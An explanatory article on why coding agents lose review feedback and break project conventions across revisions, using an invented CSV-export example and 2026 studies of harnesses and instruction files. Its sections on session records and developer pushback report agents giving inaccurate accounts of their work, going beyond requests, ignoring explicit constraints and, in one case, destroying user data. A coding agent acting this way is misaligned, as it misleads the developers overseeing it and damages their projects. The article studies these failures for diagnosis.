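# Why coding agents lose feedback and ignore project conventions across revisions, and what reduces it

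## How a coding agent works through successive revisions

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used ones. An ordinary program, the harness, surrounds the model. It supplies the tools, assembles the text that the model sees and runs the commands that the model asks for. (Some papers say scaffold.)

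After a coding agent writes a first version, someone usually reads the code and asks for changes. The agent answers with a revision, meaning one round of changes to the code. Agents are now good at making code work, but less good at keeping it to a project's standards over several revisions. They undo changes that a reviewer asked for, break the project's conventions (its rules and habits for writing, testing, naming and documenting code), and write new code where a working version already exists. Which text the model receives at each step explains much of this.

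### The loop, step by step

When a developer types a request into Codex, the harness puts other text ahead of it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the parts: OpenAI's general instructions to the model, the definitions of the tools, a message about which folders and commands the agent may use, any instructions from the user and the project, and a note of the current folder. Makers usually call the general instructions the system prompt. The project's instructions come from an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness gives the agent at the start of a session, which is one continuous run with one conversation history.

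The model then writes either a final message or a tool call, for example to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the call and its output to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model, which generates the next action. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message with no tool call. If the developer replies, the harness appends the reply to everything so far and the loop starts again.

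*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small teaching agent, Ark, whose loop takes only 18 lines of Python. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source harnesses, found that seven use this plain loop as their main structure.

The harness resends earlier text because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent can use a reviewer's comment only while the comment is still in the text that the harness sends. Harnesses differ in how much they resend. Codex sends the full conversation until it gets too long for the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. It then replaces the history with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Ark sends only its last four steps, plus a list of the files it has opened and the searches it has run, so a file's contents are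 no longer in the model's input a few steps after the model opens it.

The developer's prompt can be a tiny part of what the model reads. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest release of every agent, the typed prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. That prompt was only 21 characters long and the folder was empty, so a real task would take a larger share. In Claude Code, the harness added about 74,000 characters, 57,000 of them tool definitions. Some of the harness text governs coding style. In 186 of the 493 Claude Code releases captured, it included an instruction to add no code comments unless the user asked for them. More recent releases instruct the model to match the comment density of the surrounding code. A project's comments could therefore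 change after an upgrade even if nobody had edited its instruction file.

The main thing missing from the first request is the project's code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in Claude Code the instruction file comes right after the system prompt, under a heading that tells the model to follow it exactly, whereas existing code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file. Unless the agent looks for an existing function, or something in the text mentions it, the model can't know that the project has one.

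### What survives from one revision to the next

If the second revision happens in the same session as the first, the model still has the earlier conversation, including the reviewer's comments and the agent's replies. The history also contains each file as it was when the agent opened it, and that version may be out of date. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code deals with this by adding a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk.

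When a new session starts, the files on disk are still there, and so is the version history, the record of past changes that a tool such as git keeps. The instruction file loads again, but the earlier conversation does not, unless the product provides a way to keep it. In Claude Code, a user can reopen a saved session. The agent also writes notes for itself as it works, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them load at the start of each session. Of the 13 harnesses that Rombaut examined in early 2026, five carried no memory from one session to the next. OpenCode stored whole sessions in a database so that users could resume them, and Codex ran a background process that extracted notes from recent sessions.

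The reasons behind earlier choices are the easiest thing to lose. Code shows which option somebody chose, but seldom which one they rejected or why. A commit message (the note that goes with a saved change) or a discussion on a site such as GitHub may explain the choice, but the agent has to read them, and nothing in the loop requires it to. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) argues that if a team leaves a rule in conversation, the project has no way to reject the same mistake when it recurs.

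### Code review, and an invented example

Most established projects accept a change only after someone other than its author has read it. The author, human or agent, opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. In code review, another developer reads the proposal and either accepts it or asks for changes. A review comment is a remark by the reviewer, usually attached to a particular line.

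Test suites and linters do part of the checking. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. A linter reads the source code without running it and flags patterns that break the project's rules, such as unused imports. Some harnesses build both into the loop. Aider's, for example, runs the linter and the tests after the model edits the code and sends any errors back to the model for another try.

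Human reviewers often object to code that works. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, to let users leave certain extra fields out of the output. The first version did this, but a reviewer pointed out that it also changed a public interface that other people's programs relied on. The reviewer suggested adding a parameter instead, and the contributor did.

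Later sections return to the following invented example. A company has a Python web application for managing orders. A developer asks a coding agent to add a CSV export, a link that downloads the orders as a plain-text table for use in a spreadsheet.

The first revision works. The agent has installed an outside library to build the table, written a few lines to format the dates, and made the export answer a faulty request with a plain English sentence. The reviewer leaves three comments:

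- Use the existing date helper, `format_date`.
- Add no new dependency (an outside package that the project must install and keep up to date). Python's built-in CSV module is enough.
- Return errors in the project's usual form, a JSON object with a code and a message.

The project's AGENTS.md already states the rule about errors. Nobody has written the other two down anywhere except in the review.

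The second revision includes all three changes, and the reviewer accepts them. The reviewer then asks for two additions. Users should be able to pick a date range, which should appear in the file name, and the export should handle a very large number of orders.

The agent makes the third revision the next day, in a new session. Both additions work and every test passes, but the agent has brought back the outside library to handle the large exports. When a user picks an end date before the start date, the new code returns the error as a plain sentence, although the older errors are still returned as JSON. The agent has also written a function to build the file name, `date_to_text`, that does exactly what `format_date` does, even though code a few lines away still calls `format_date`.

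### Defining the three failures

The returning library is a case of undone feedback. A reviewer asked for a change, the agent made it and the reviewer accepted it, but a later revision removed it although nobody had asked for that. The term doesn't cover feedback that the agent never acted on, which is also common. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of language models that revise their answers under repeated feedback, found that 22% of 842 revisions were unhelpful, 34% addressed some of the feedback and 44% addressed all of it. The term also doesn't cover feedback that the reviewer has since replaced. In that case the agent should drop the old requirement, and code that still follows it is stale behaviour.

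Undone feedback overlaps with regression, in which a later revision breaks behaviour that was correct after an earlier one, but feedback can also be undone without changing behaviour. The export, for example, behaves identically with and without the outside library. *Seq@K* reports the underlying pattern, in which a revision addresses the current feedback and in doing so breaks a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This was most pronounced on tasks with many requirements and less so on the coding benchmarks. The weaker effect on coding benchmarks is perhaps only slightly reassuring, since a pull request with a page of review comments is also a task with many requirements.

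An agent breaks a convention when its new code departs from a project's rule or habit in a place where that rule or habit applies. Some conventions are in the instruction file, and others are visible only in the surrounding code or in old reviews. Vague ones, such as "Write clean code", are hard to judge. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), which compares agents' commits with their projects' instruction files, covers only instructions that are explicit, actionable and observable. Those criteria are a sensible test for calling a convention broken, and "Return errors as a JSON object with a code and a message" meets them.

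The second date function is a case of rewriting something that exists. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a measure of this failure. It counts an existing function as re-implemented if the agent's new code does not call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the existing function calls, excluding those built into the language. The measure applies only to functions that call at least three others, presumably because overlap means little below that. It therefore misses small helpers, such as a date formatter that calls one or two functions, which seem like the kind of code an agent would sooner write than look up.

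One piece of code can fall under more than one heading. If the third revision had also replaced the original call to `format_date`, that edit would have both undone feedback and duplicated a helper.

### Why passing tests can hide all three

A test checks only what somebody thought to put into it. In the example, one test downloads the export and compares the rows. It passes with the outside library because the rows are the same as those from the built-in module. Another test sends an impossible date range and checks that the application refuses it, so it passes even if the refusal is in plain English.

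Even on a toy benchmark of ten tasks, Valente's Ark, running on a small model, failed two after passing all the tests available to it. In one, it raised the wrong type of error for a case those tests did not cover. In the other, it renamed a function but missed some places that used the old name.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a Python web framework, that produced duplicate results from database queries. Years ago, someone fixed it with a call to `distinct()`, which passed every test and was merged. Developers later removed the call because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The bug then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix. When Yu and colleagues gave the bug to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used `distinct()`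 and passed every test in the benchmark.

The same researchers extracted 1,787 design constraints from past reviews in six projects and checked whether agents' fixes for 495 issues met them. Fewer than half of the fixes that passed the tests also met all the constraints that applied. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to meeting the constraints, with an association never above 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model judged compliance, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

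He and colleagues avoided that problem by writing a separate executable test for each constraint. They built 303 repair tasks, gave the agents the constraint along with the task, and ran four models. Of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (about a third) broke the constraint. The researchers chose tasks in which a natural-looking fix would pass the tests and still break the rule, and they dropped review comments about naming and formatting, so this is not an estimate for everyday pull requests. The figure does show that agents often break a requirement they have in writing and still pass the ordinary tests.

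Older evidence from maintainers supports this. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after the study adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Their reasons included bugs and failure to follow the project's standards. The agents had no chance to revise their work, and the figure is now out of date because the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

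With some effort, a team can write tests for the first two failures in the example, one that compares the list of dependencies with an approved list and one that checks the form of the error. Duplication is harder to catch this way, because testing the output of two functions can't distinguish them if they return the same thing. Ma and colleagues had agents work through chains of five successive tasks, each in a fresh session that built on the agent's own earlier code. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained a re-implemented function, while the share of tests passed had barely moved. Duplication causes problems when the code has to change. If the company in the example changes its date format, somebody will edit `format_date`, which will change the dates in the table but not the one in the file name.

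## Diagnosing why an instruction was not followed

When an agent ignores an instruction, most people repeat it more firmly. This often works for the moment, but the failure comes back if the real cause was that the harness never sent the instruction to the model, or that the instruction had two reasonable readings. Five questions separate the main causes:

1. Did the instruction reach the model?
2. Was it clear?
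3. Was it still in the context window when the agent acted?
4. Did a default habit override it?
5. Did the agent follow it at first and undo it later?

It pays to take them in this order, since rewording a rule is wasted effort if the model never received it.

### Reading the session record

Most of the evidence is in the session log, where the harness records the prompts, the agent's replies and the tool calls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) divides what an agent leaves behind into a plan, a report and a log of the tool calls it executed. The agent writes the plan and the report, so only the tool-call log shows what it did. If the agent reports that the linter passed, the log should contain the command and its output.

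Agents' reports on their own work are wrong often enough to justify checking them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an inaccurate self-report in 22.58% of the failures it collected from real sessions. In one session, a developer asked the agent to check a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were complete, and the developer then ran into an error about a missing database column.

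An agent's explanation of why it failed is equally suspect. A model that writes "I lost track of your earlier instruction" is producing a plausible sentence from its current input, which doesn't list what the harness left out.

The record usually holds the conversation as the product stores it, which can differ from the request that the harness sends to the model. Paixão and colleagues avoided this problem by intercepting the requests. A team that runs an open-source harness can log them instead.

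### Did the instruction reach the model?

An instruction can reach the model by several routes, including the system prompt, a project file and the user's messages. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, calls these routes surfaces. The first step is to identify the route the instruction should have taken, then search for its wording in the record of the session where the agent broke it. For a rule in an instruction file, the record should show that the harness loaded the file. The text of a review comment should appear before the agent's next edit, either in a message or in the output of a tool call that fetched the review.

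In the CSV export example, the library came back because the model had no instruction about dependencies, unless the agent fetched the old review in its new session. The rule about JSON errors did reach the model, through AGENTS.md, so a missing instruction doesn't explain why the model broke it.

If a subagent (a separate model run with its own conversation) wrote the offending code, the text to search for the instruction is the prompt that the main agent wrote for it. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of recorded sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), the agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

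*Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored*, a post by the user wtfrank on Google's developer forum, describes what may be a delivery failure in the console version of Google's coding agent Antigravity. wtfrank reports that it happened twice in one week. The agent proposed a diff (the lines a change would add and remove), the user attached comments and pressed a key to send them, and the agent then proposed exactly the same diff. When asked to address the comments, the agent spent 10 to 15 turns searching the code and the conversation for them and found nothing. It acted on them only after the user retyped them.

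Staff could not reproduce the problem and asked for details, so the user posted a full trace. In it, the client still displays the comment beside line 192 of the file, but the agent writes that the feedback was in a truncated part of the conversation, which is a guess. The trace also shows that the user sent the comment while the proposed edit was awaiting approval, and that the later refusal was recorded only as "User declined the tool call". This is consistent with the client storing the comment but never passing it to the model, though only the request sent to the model could confirm that.

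### Was it clear?

The best sign that an instruction was unclear is a correction that adds information the instruction lacked. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling, which the agent called pagination. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. Both readings of the request were reasonable, and it didn't specify which one the developer meant.

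Project conventions make gaps between an instruction and its intent more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which studies how to reward coding agents in training, notes that the written instruction conveys only part of a task's real intent, which may rest on offline discussions, old conventions or maintainers' expectations.

An instruction may have been unclear even if the agent asked no questions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

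In the export example, the reviewer wrote "Use the existing date helper" about the dates in the table. A human colleague would probably apply the comment to the file name as well, but the comment doesn't mention other places. The model might therefore have written the duplicate function even if it had received the comment.

### Was it still in the context window when the agent acted?

The instruction may have been lost if the history was compacted between the instruction and the edit that broke it. Some records mark where compaction happened. In those that don't, a sharp fall in the number of input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) from one request to the next is a good clue. If the record includes the shortened history, the reader can check whether the instruction is still there. With a harness like Ark, which sends only the last four steps, counting the steps between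 the instruction and the edit is enough to tell whether the model still received it.

An agent can also become less likely to follow an instruction as a session gets longer, even if the instruction is still in its context. Logs won't show this directly. A rough test is to give the same instruction and task to a fresh session several times. If the agent complies each time, the length of the original session is a more likely cause. A single run is weak evidence because the same agent can behave differently on identical input.

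### Did a default habit override it?

Typically, the instruction was present and clear, but the agent did what most other projects do. Tang and colleagues give several examples. Agents refused to call an available model because their knowledge of models was out of date. They added checks for unusual cases to scripts that the developer had asked them to keep minimal. One agent joined its commands with `&&`, which works in Bash but failed in the developer's version of PowerShell.

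An agent's habits can come from the harness as well as from training. The harness's system prompt may contain an instruction that conflicts with the project's, such as the rule against code comments in some Claude Code releases, so it is worth reading that prompt before blaming the model.

This diagnosis is reached by ruling out the others, and it will often be the one left. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents obey constraints, meaning instructions about how to do the work, such as "reproduce the bug before you fix it". The constraints were written into the task itself, so the agents had them at the start. Five engineers checked the constraints from 50 of the 358 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible. The best of 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of individual constraints. It met every requirement on the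 checklist in only 19.0% of tasks, though this strict measure counts a lower-priority constraint as missed even when the agent rightly gave it up for a higher-priority one.

Agents did worst on constraints about reporting what they had done (41.0%) and the order of work (50.1%). They did best on constraints about dependencies (72.4%), although that figure is based on only 49 constraints. Prohibitions are easier to obey because an agent that does nothing unusual satisfies them.

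In the export example, the plain-English error may belong under this heading, because the harness had loaded the JSON rule and the rule was clear. If the record shows no compaction, habit is a reasonable guess, since a lot of web code returns errors as plain sentences. The team could check by running the task several times with the rule and several times without it. If the plain-English error appears about equally often in both sets of runs, the rule is having little effect.

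### Did the agent follow it at first and undo it later?

The version history is a better place than the conversation to find out when an agent stopped following an instruction. The task is to find the first revision that satisfies the instruction, then the first later one that doesn't. This is quick when the instruction involves specific text, such as a library name, because Git can search for changes that added or removed it.

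Once the breaking revision is known, the other four questions apply to the session that produced it. In the example, the agent followed the comment about dependencies as long as it had the comment. Someone who looked only at the final code might conclude that the agent disregards such comments, and reword this one more strongly.

An agent can also follow an instruction and then overwrite its own work in the same session, before anyone saves a version. In that case, a reviewer can check the sequence of file edits in the tool-call log instead of the version history.

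### What developers push back on

Tang and colleagues give the broadest picture of how often each kind of failure occurs. They combined public logs from a tool called SpecStory (14,789 sessions, September 2024 to April 2026) and an earlier release of SWE-chat (5,785 sessions), for a total of 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories. They counted a failure only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected.

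A language model, GPT-5.4, read every session and extracted a total of 29,896 candidate episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model rejected nearly half of them, most often because the log did not show whether the agent had acted, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93%. They also rated how completely the method had found the real episodes in 30 sessions, and gave it 1.77 out of 2.

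GPT-5.4 then labelled every episode with one or more of seven symptoms:

| Symptom | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
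| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Constraint violations rank first, but the method is more likely to detect them than other failures. A developer is likely to complain in the chat when the agent breaks an explicit instruction, but may simply fix a small bug without mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge this bias. Comparing commits with the project's written rules also catches violations that nobody complained about.

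In 90.50% of episodes, the damage was limited to lost effort and trust, and only 11 episodes caused harm that was hard to reverse. Developers did much to prevent worse damage. Just 9.33% of episodes have a resolution recorded in the log, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

Constraint violations make up a larger share of episodes on the command line (half) than in editors (a third), but they occur less often per user turn. Episodes of any kind were much rarer on the command line, at 0.051 per user turn against 0.132 in editors, which works out to roughly 2.5 constraint violations per hundred turns on the command line and 4 in editors. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the interface itself.

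If a session contained a failure, the next session in the same repository had a 0.519 chance of containing one too, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. Each of the seven symptoms was also more likely than chance to recur in the next session. An uncorrected cause, such as a missing rule, could explain this pattern, but so could differences in how hard projects are and how much developers complain. The study doesn't separate these explanations. The pattern is still a good reason to check the previous session's record when diagnosing a failure. If the developer made the same correction there, another correction in the chat is unlikely to last.

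Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of all episodes. The fitted decline is about 0.12 episodes per turn over the fifteen months, which is large compared with the averages above. Constraint violations per turn have therefore probably fallen too, but more slowly than coding errors. Some of the decline may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn. All the sessions predate the models now in use.

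### What a chat log can't show about causes

The study also gave each episode one or two causes:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow a clear instruction, with no more specific cause visible | 36.49% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% |
| Developer's instruction left a gap | 15.36% |
| Agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% |
| Agent chose to go beyond the request | 9.47% |
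| Context loss | 4.30% |
| Default habit overrode the instruction | 2.44% |

At face value, agents rarely lose earlier instructions and very often disregard instructions that they have. The definitions don't support that reading.

The study's codebook applies the label "context loss" when the agent's output conflicts with something established earlier in the conversation, whether or not the agent had forgotten it. The top category is a catch-all for cases where the instruction was clear and nothing in the conversation suggests a more specific cause. Suppose a developer writes at turn 3 that the agent must not change the database's structure. At turn 30 the harness compacts the history and drops that sentence, and at turn 40 the agent changes the structure. The chat log contains both the instruction and the violation. A judge could defend either label, but neither would record that the sentence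 was missing from the model's input.

The judge assigned causes from only a short description of each episode and a few quoted turns. The study reports direct evidence in the log for 94.18% of the residual cases, but this can only be evidence that the developer gave an instruction and the agent broke it. A chat log can't contain evidence that no other mechanism was at work. The study's finding that 73.68% of constraint violations stem from a failure to follow instructions is close to circular, because the two labels describe nearly the same event.

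Cause was also one of the least reliable labels. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time, and the experts had matched each other 65% of the time before they conferred. The symptoms are not sharply defined either. The study's featured example of a constraint violation is a session in which an agent's changes to a cloud configuration destroyed user data and then put it at risk again. The quoted turns contain a furious complaint, but no earlier instruction that the agent broke.

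"Cannot determine" never appears alongside another cause, so it can be added to the residual category without double counting. Together, the two categories cover 63% of episodes, and for these the study identifies no mechanism. The study shows that developers often see explicit instructions broken, but it can't show how often the model still had the instruction.

ANCHOR used a language model to label the causes of 20,726 failures. The model attributed 38.2% to the agent not perceiving the constraint, 21.9% to the agent giving it a low priority and only 6.9% to interference from the harness. Zhu and colleagues warn that these labels are not causal measurements, and their comparison of two harnesses supports the warning. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4-Mini met 58.5% of the requirements in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did about ten points better in Cline. These are single runs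 and the harnesses differ in many ways, but a gap of nearly 28 points would be unlikely if the harness hardly mattered. Different prompts and tools can affect whether a model notices a constraint, and the judge would label a resulting failure "not perceived" rather than harness interference.

Better causal evidence requires capturing the requests the model receives, or changing one thing at a time and rerunning the task. Researchers have done something like this for compaction by measuring constraint loss directly on SWE-chat sessions. A developer with one failure to explain can usually rerun the task, which is an advantage over a researcher with 16,118 failures to explain.

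### Do training rewards favour tests over constraints?

Tang and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for the trend, though their data can't test it. Coding models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well when the model attempts tasks. Passing tests is easier to reward than obeying a particular developer's constraints or reporting honestly. This would make coding errors fall faster than constraint violations, as the shares suggest they did.

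The paper also reports that constraint violations and faulty code appeared in the same session less often than chance would predict, which suggests that following constraints and writing correct code are separate abilities. Part of this effect could come from pooling command-line sessions with other sessions, since command-line sessions have more of one problem and less of the other.

Published accounts of training partly fit the premise. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built for coding, names unit test results as the primary criterion, so that solving the issue stays the agent's highest priority. The training also rewards behaviour such as grouping tool calls sensibly, and penalises an agent for not running the relevant tests after a fix. These examples are general good practice and don't teach a model to obey a rule specific to one project. Cursor, which makes a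 popular AI code editor, lists "behavioral reward development" among the ingredients of its own model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), so at least some developers reward more than test results.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which trained copies of one model with different rewards, comes closest to a controlled test. Rewarding only correct solutions raised the share of issues solved on the first attempt from 35.2% to 39.6%, but the precision of the agent's own checks rose only from 26.8% to 28.5%. With an added reward for checking, precision reached 38.4% and the share of issues solved reached 40.7%. In this case, the model mostly improved at what the training rewarded. Because the experiment concerned checking, applying its result to developers' constraints is an extrapolation.

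ANCHOR provides some evidence against the hypothesis that training on tests teaches models to sacrifice constraints. Across its 19 combinations of model and harness, those that completed more tasks also met more of the requirements, with a rank correlation of 0.91, whereas the hypothesis might lead one to expect the opposite. A milder version still seems plausible, in which constraint following improves with general ability but more slowly than it would if it were rewarded directly. Nobody appears to have tested this by training the same model with and without a reward for obeying developers' constraints.

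### Pushback and surviving code in SWE-chat

SWE-chat has grown a lot since Tang and colleagues used it. Its sessions come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs coding sessions and links them to commits, and agreed to make the logs public. The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts from 707 repositories.

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% with interruptions included. Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 episodes per turn on the command line, mostly because the two studies use different definitions. Baumann and colleagues count any correction, rejection or report of a failure, including corrections that supply information the agent never had. Tang and colleagues kept only well-documented breakdowns and could merge several complaints into one episode. Neither study's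 figure is the rate at which agents ignore instructions, and quoting the 46% that way would be badly misleading.

In one unambiguous case, a user asked for an update to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The instruction was only one prompt old, so compaction probably wasn't the cause.

About 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and developers chose not to keep most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in the April 2026 release, but the newer data cover more than three times as many repositories and a different mix of agents, so the rise is weak evidence that agents improved. Developers never commit the logs of sessions they abandon altogether, so the 59.4% is probably too high. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

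### Why rejected pull requests reveal so little

Rejected pull requests often don't show what an agent did wrong, because nobody wrote down a reason for the rejection. This was the most common finding when several research teams read hundreds of them, all drawn from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub from 2025.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) found no explicit feedback in 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests. This has little to do with AI, since the human-written pull requests in the sample lacked feedback almost as often (62.4%, against 69.0% for agents). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejected bug fixes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi et al., 2026) found no clear reason for a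 smaller share, 33.1% of 353 rejections, probably in part because it first excluded pull requests without human comments. It attributed another 31.2% to workflow, such as duplicates and inactivity, and only 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent.

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests and attributed only 9 to an agent misunderstanding or failing to follow a reviewer's instructions. That count may understate the problem, because 228 of the 600 had received no meaningful human review and so had no instructions from a reviewer to follow. The study also recorded only one primary reason per pull request, so if a build failed, an ignored comment might not be counted. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours sorting 326 unmerged fixes into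 12 reasons for failure, which suggests how much work it takes to reconstruct a decision that a reviewer could have explained in a sentence.

Broken conventions may be more visible in accepted pull requests. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 of these. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% the reviewer changed the code before merging it. These interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions, and rarely with the core function. When a reviewer fixes a convention violation without commenting, the merged code is right, but the agent has no record of the correction in its next session unless it reads that commit.

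## Writing the project's conventions into an instruction file

In the CSV export example, the rules about the date helper and new dependencies existed only in a code review, so the agent's next session began without them. Adding them to AGENTS.md would make them available in every session, because the harness loads that file each time. The agent could still break them, as it did the rule about JSON errors, which was in AGENTS.md all along.

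### How the file reaches the model

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads at most one instruction file per folder, from the top of the project down to the folder it is working in. It joins the files in that order, so the nearest file comes last and overrides the more general ones. It stops adding files when their total size reaches a limit, 32 kibibytes by default. In a large project, the files left out are presumably the nearest and most specific ones.

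Claude Code reads its instructions from CLAUDE.md. A project keeps one at its top level, and a user can keep a personal one that applies to every project. A project with only an AGENTS.md used to need a CLAUDE.md that pointed to it. According to *Claude Code Memory*, Claude Code has fallen back to AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026 when it finds no CLAUDE.md. Users can check that the fallback worked by running `/memory`, which lists an AGENTS.md loaded this way, according to claude.nagdy.me, an unofficial guide.

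Both products give the model the rules as text, but this does not force the model to follow them. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration".

### What projects write

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is an October 2026 census of 22,854 public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level, and another 2.8% used only some other format. Among the 89 most popular repositories, 59.6% had a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In the 2,388 repositories with both files, CLAUDE.md usually just points to AGENTS.md, but in 598 of them the files have separate content that somebody has to keep consistent.

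The median project has 818 words of instructions, and a tenth of projects have more than 3,010. Zarzycki had language models split the text into 341,852 statements and label them. In the average project, 52.6% of statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions of the project, and the rest were references such as commands and links. Rules most often concerned code conventions (74.4% of projects), building and delivery (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%). About half the projects had a rule about verifying work before calling it done.

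The models' subject labels are unreliable. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models on the subject area only 43–50% of the time. They agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description 82–83% of the time.

Some conventions differ so much between projects that an agent can't guess them. Of the files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting the AI agent and 3.5% require it. A model with either default will break the rule in some of these projects unless the rule is in its input.

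### Solving the task, spending less and following the convention

An instruction file may help an agent solve more tasks, work faster or more cheaply, or follow the project's conventions. Study results differ across these outcomes, and people often cite a finding about one as if it settled the others.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how instruction files affect agents' success at solving tasks. They built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. They then tested four combinations of model and harness with no file, with a model-written file and with the developers' own file. Across the four combinations, agents solved an average of 59.6% of tasks without a file, 57.8% with a model-written file and 62.0% with the developers' file. Neither kind of file differed significantly from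 no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. On 300 older tasks from popular projects, model-written files again made no significant difference.

Model-written instruction files raised the cost of running the model by 20–23%, and the developers' own files raised it by about 19%. Agents with either kind of file ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. GPT-5.2 also produced 14–22% more reasoning tokens with a model-written file and 20% more with the developers' file. These models are from 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

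Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that the file reduced Codex's running time and output tokens. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, median running time fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the studies measured different things. Output tokens are a small part of what a model processes. The median run without the file produced about 2,900 output tokens and took in about 117,000 input tokens. With the file, median input rose by 3%, but neither input nor total tokens changed significantly. Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, which includes the text the model reads, so an agent can finish sooner and write less without costing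 less.

The tasks and files also differed. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in up to five files, and only instruction files that covered conventions, project structure and a project description. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed larger changes and took the developers' files as they found them. When they removed the section on testing from model-written files, the cost with GPT-5.2 fell by 16–21% and success did not change significantly. So part of the extra cost pays for extra testing, which a team may want. Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the agent's changes were correct, so their savings could include runs that stopped too early, although they found no empty or trivial outputs among the 50 they checked.

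The two studies still differ on exploration. Lulla and colleagues suspect that the file saves an agent from exploring the project, while Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents explore more with it. Both studies ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2, so the choice of agent doesn't explain the difference. A team that cares about cost should measure it on its own tasks.

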